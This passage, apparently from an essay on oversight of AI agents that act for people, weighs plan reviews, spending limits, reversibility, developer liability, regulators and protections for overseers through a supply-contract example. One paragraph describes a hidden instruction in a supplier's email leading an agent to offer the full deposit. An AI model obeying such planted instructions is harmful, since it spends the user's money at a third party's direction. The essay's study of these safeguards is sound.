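Maria's agent might take 40 steps to arrange the supply contract, from requesting quotes to signing. Advice on every step would be slow and expensive, and most of the steps would look harmless. An advocate could do more good by reviewing the plan before the agent starts, when Maria can still change it easily. The advocate could ask how much the agent may spend, what it may offer as security and which other suppliers it will consider.

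Reviewing a plan can also reveal a danger that no single step shows. Reading the payroll and emailing an accountant may each be fine, but a plan that does both might disclose everyone's salary.

But a plan can be vague, and an agent may not follow it. If Maria approves "suitable security for the supplier", she hasn't approved pledging the building. The plan needs limits that software can enforce, such as a maximum price and a list of assets the agent can't touch.

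Maria may not have authorised a step even if it falls within those limits. Surapani and colleagues separate the authority a person has delegated from the source of the information that prompts an action. Suppose Maria allows a deposit of up to £10,000, and a hidden instruction in the supplier's email makes the agent offer the full amount. Although the agent has authority to pay a deposit, the supplier has no right to decide how much.

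Advice on the plan can't replace advice on the pledge, because the final terms, including the clause on page 212, didn't exist when the agent made its plan. The advocate should review the deal again before the agent signs, and whenever the agent wants to go beyond the plan.

### Cheaper ways to prevent harm

The argument for advocates assumes that no cheaper safeguard is as good at making approval informed or voluntary. Some cheaper safeguards may prevent more harm than an advocate would, even if they don't make anyone's approval valid.

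Automated checkers, for example, can screen thousands of small actions for the few that almost everyone would reject, but they can't settle a choice like the pledge, which depends on what Maria wants.

Making actions reversible can also prevent harm. If the agent's signature had no effect until Maria confirmed it a week later, a careless click this afternoon would do her no harm. Software can keep deleted files for a month or hold a payment overnight. If she can change her mind without losing anything, it matters much less whether her first approval was valid. But the supplier may refuse to wait, and a delay can't help once a competitor has read a confidential document.

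Another option is liability that approval can't remove. The developer would have to compensate Maria for a bad pledge even if she had clicked "approve", unless it could show that it had acted properly. Htin describes how a human overseer can otherwise become a "liability sponge". After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while the safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide.

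Htin would put more of the burden on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is often the developer. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Htin prefers this to strict liability, which would make even careful developers pay. Htin fears that strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development.

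If developers remained liable even after a user approved an action, they would have less to gain from uninformed approval. This works best when money can make up for the loss, as with an overpriced order. It works less well if the developer goes bankrupt or if the user becomes reckless because somebody else will pay. Compensation also doesn't settle whether the agent was entitled to act. Someone who takes your car without permission has wronged you even if he pays for the petrol and the damage.

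### Cheaper ways to make approval valid

Limits set in advance can do more, because a person can use them to authorize later actions. Before any supplier has made an offer, Maria could allow her agent to sign contracts worth up to £30,000 and forbid it to put property at risk. Contracts within those limits could have her valid authorization without further approval or advice, because she can understand the instruction and gives it before the agent is arguing for a particular deal.

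People often set limits badly, though. Many Claude Code users, for example, set overly broad standing rules. Maria also can't foresee every kind of contract, and the agent may later ask her to raise a limit, so she would again have to judge a request from the agent. The same triggers should therefore apply to a request to loosen a limit as to the actions it would allow, but she should be able to tighten a limit at any time.

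Evidence about the agent could help her decide how far to loosen a limit. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose "justified delegation", in which people give an agent more scope only where there is evidence that its authority is limited, that someone would notice its failures and that people could recover from them safely. They offer this as a guide to judgment, not a certified score. It suits the clerk's routine purchases better than a pledge that Maria's firm may make only once, because a company can collect months of results for the purchases.

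A delay before approval can also make the approval valid if the person could understand the action given enough time. Htin discusses "friction roles", in which people deliberately slow down an automated decision. For example, a sentencing system might require a judge to record her reasoning before it shows her a risk score. Maria could record her own reasoning before reading the agent's recommendation with almost no effort, but she still wouldn't know what is on page 212.

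The assumption that no cheaper safeguard works as well as an advocate is therefore false for many everyday actions. It is most plausible when an action would cause a large, lasting loss, falls outside limits the person understood when she set them, and is one she couldn't judge by herself even with another week to consider it.

### Taking the decision away from the approver

A regulator or an expert panel could decide whether the agent may act. This makes most sense when other people bear the risk, because the approver can't consent for them. The AI Act's rule on police searches is a good model for handling refusals. If the authority refuses permission, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search.

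A panel without that kind of power may achieve little. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A panel can also be slow, or come to depend on the companies it regulates. In Maria's case, a panel would substitute its judgment for hers about her own property, so although its permission might make the deal lawful, the deal still wouldn't be her choice.

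The law could also forbid the action altogether. A ban is right when no approval by the user could justify the action. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The person harmed isn't the user, so better advice to the user wouldn't address the harm.

Banning agents from arranging pledges is harder to defend, because some pledges are good for the firm. A narrower ban would stop agents from signing pledges but let Maria sign one herself. That would prevent her from approving a pledge with a hurried click, but if the agent had already talked her into the deal, she might print the contract and sign it.

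### The professional overseer

The purchasing clerk may know that a purchase is bad and approve it anyway because her manager wants the queue cleared. An adviser who tells her what she already knows won't help much.

The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give the systems' human overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the rule doesn't expressly protect an employee whose manager punishes her for using that authority.

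Such pressure can defeat oversight even when staff have the power to object. The EDPS discusses Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many notices went out without proper review.

Employees may also put their employer's interests first even when they have no target to meet. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals, some of whom received hiring or lending recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a problem for job applicants and borrowers. The clerk's case is different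 because she is supposed to protect her employer's interests, but she can easily follow her manager's wishes instead.

Employers may keep a human in the process for their own reasons. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that the law variously treats the overseer as a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input to a supply chain. In each role, oversight is also a management tool for balancing efficiency, compliance and liability. If the company mainly wants someone to blame, giving the clerk an adviser could make things worse, because her manager could then say she had every chance to refuse.

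An adviser is useful to an employee who approves AI actions only once she can act on the advice. She first needs the power to refuse, enough time to use it, and protection from punishment when she refuses in good faith. If she approves a bad purchase because her employer set an impossible pace, the employer should bear the responsibility.

A company could test which kind of help its overseers need. The EDPS describes airport scanners that occasionally show staff images of fictional threats to keep them alert. An auditor could similarly plant bad purchases in the clerk's queue, and sometimes keep her name off the refusals her manager sees. If she refused many more when her name was hidden, she would mainly need protection. If she missed them whether or not her name was hidden, she would need more time, better information or an adviser.

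### Printer paper, a building and a power grid

The triggers give different results for a small order, Maria's pledge and an action that affects a whole region. As an example of the third, suppose an agent asks an electricity company's operations director to let it control the switches on a grid that serves two million people.

| Trigger | £40 of printer paper | Maria's pledge | Control of the grid |
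|---|---|---|---|
| Large possible loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to undo | No, she can return it | Yes, once the supplier relies on it | Yes, if a blackout injures people |
| Conflict of interest | Only if the maker earns a commission | Only in the fee variant | Yes, if the agent's maker profits from the change |
| Approver can't restate the action | Unlikely | Likely, without help | Likely, for its worst effects |
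| Result | No advocate | Advocate before the agent signs | Advocate and outside approval |

Maria needs no advocate for the printer paper order, even if the agent's maker earns a commission, because the most she could lose is £40. A spending limit and a right to return the paper are enough. If the agent orders paper every hour, the limit should apply to the total spent.

Maria's pledge needs an advocate with or without the fee, because the possible loss is large, she would struggle to undo it, and pledging property is on the list. If she had already told the agent never to put property at risk, it should have looked for a deal without a pledge, and asking her to lift the limit would itself have required the advocate.

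The operations director needs an advocate too, but even excellent advice wouldn't be enough, because the director can't accept the risk of a blackout on behalf of a hospital or someone who relies on a ventilator at home. The director's approval could still satisfy a rule like the Californian bill Htin mentions, which would require human approval before AI systems take actions in critical infrastructure. A regulator should decide whether to allow the change, and could begin by allowing it at a single substation where engineers can take back control. The regulator would need its own engineers, with no ties to the agent's maker, or it would be as outmatched as the director.
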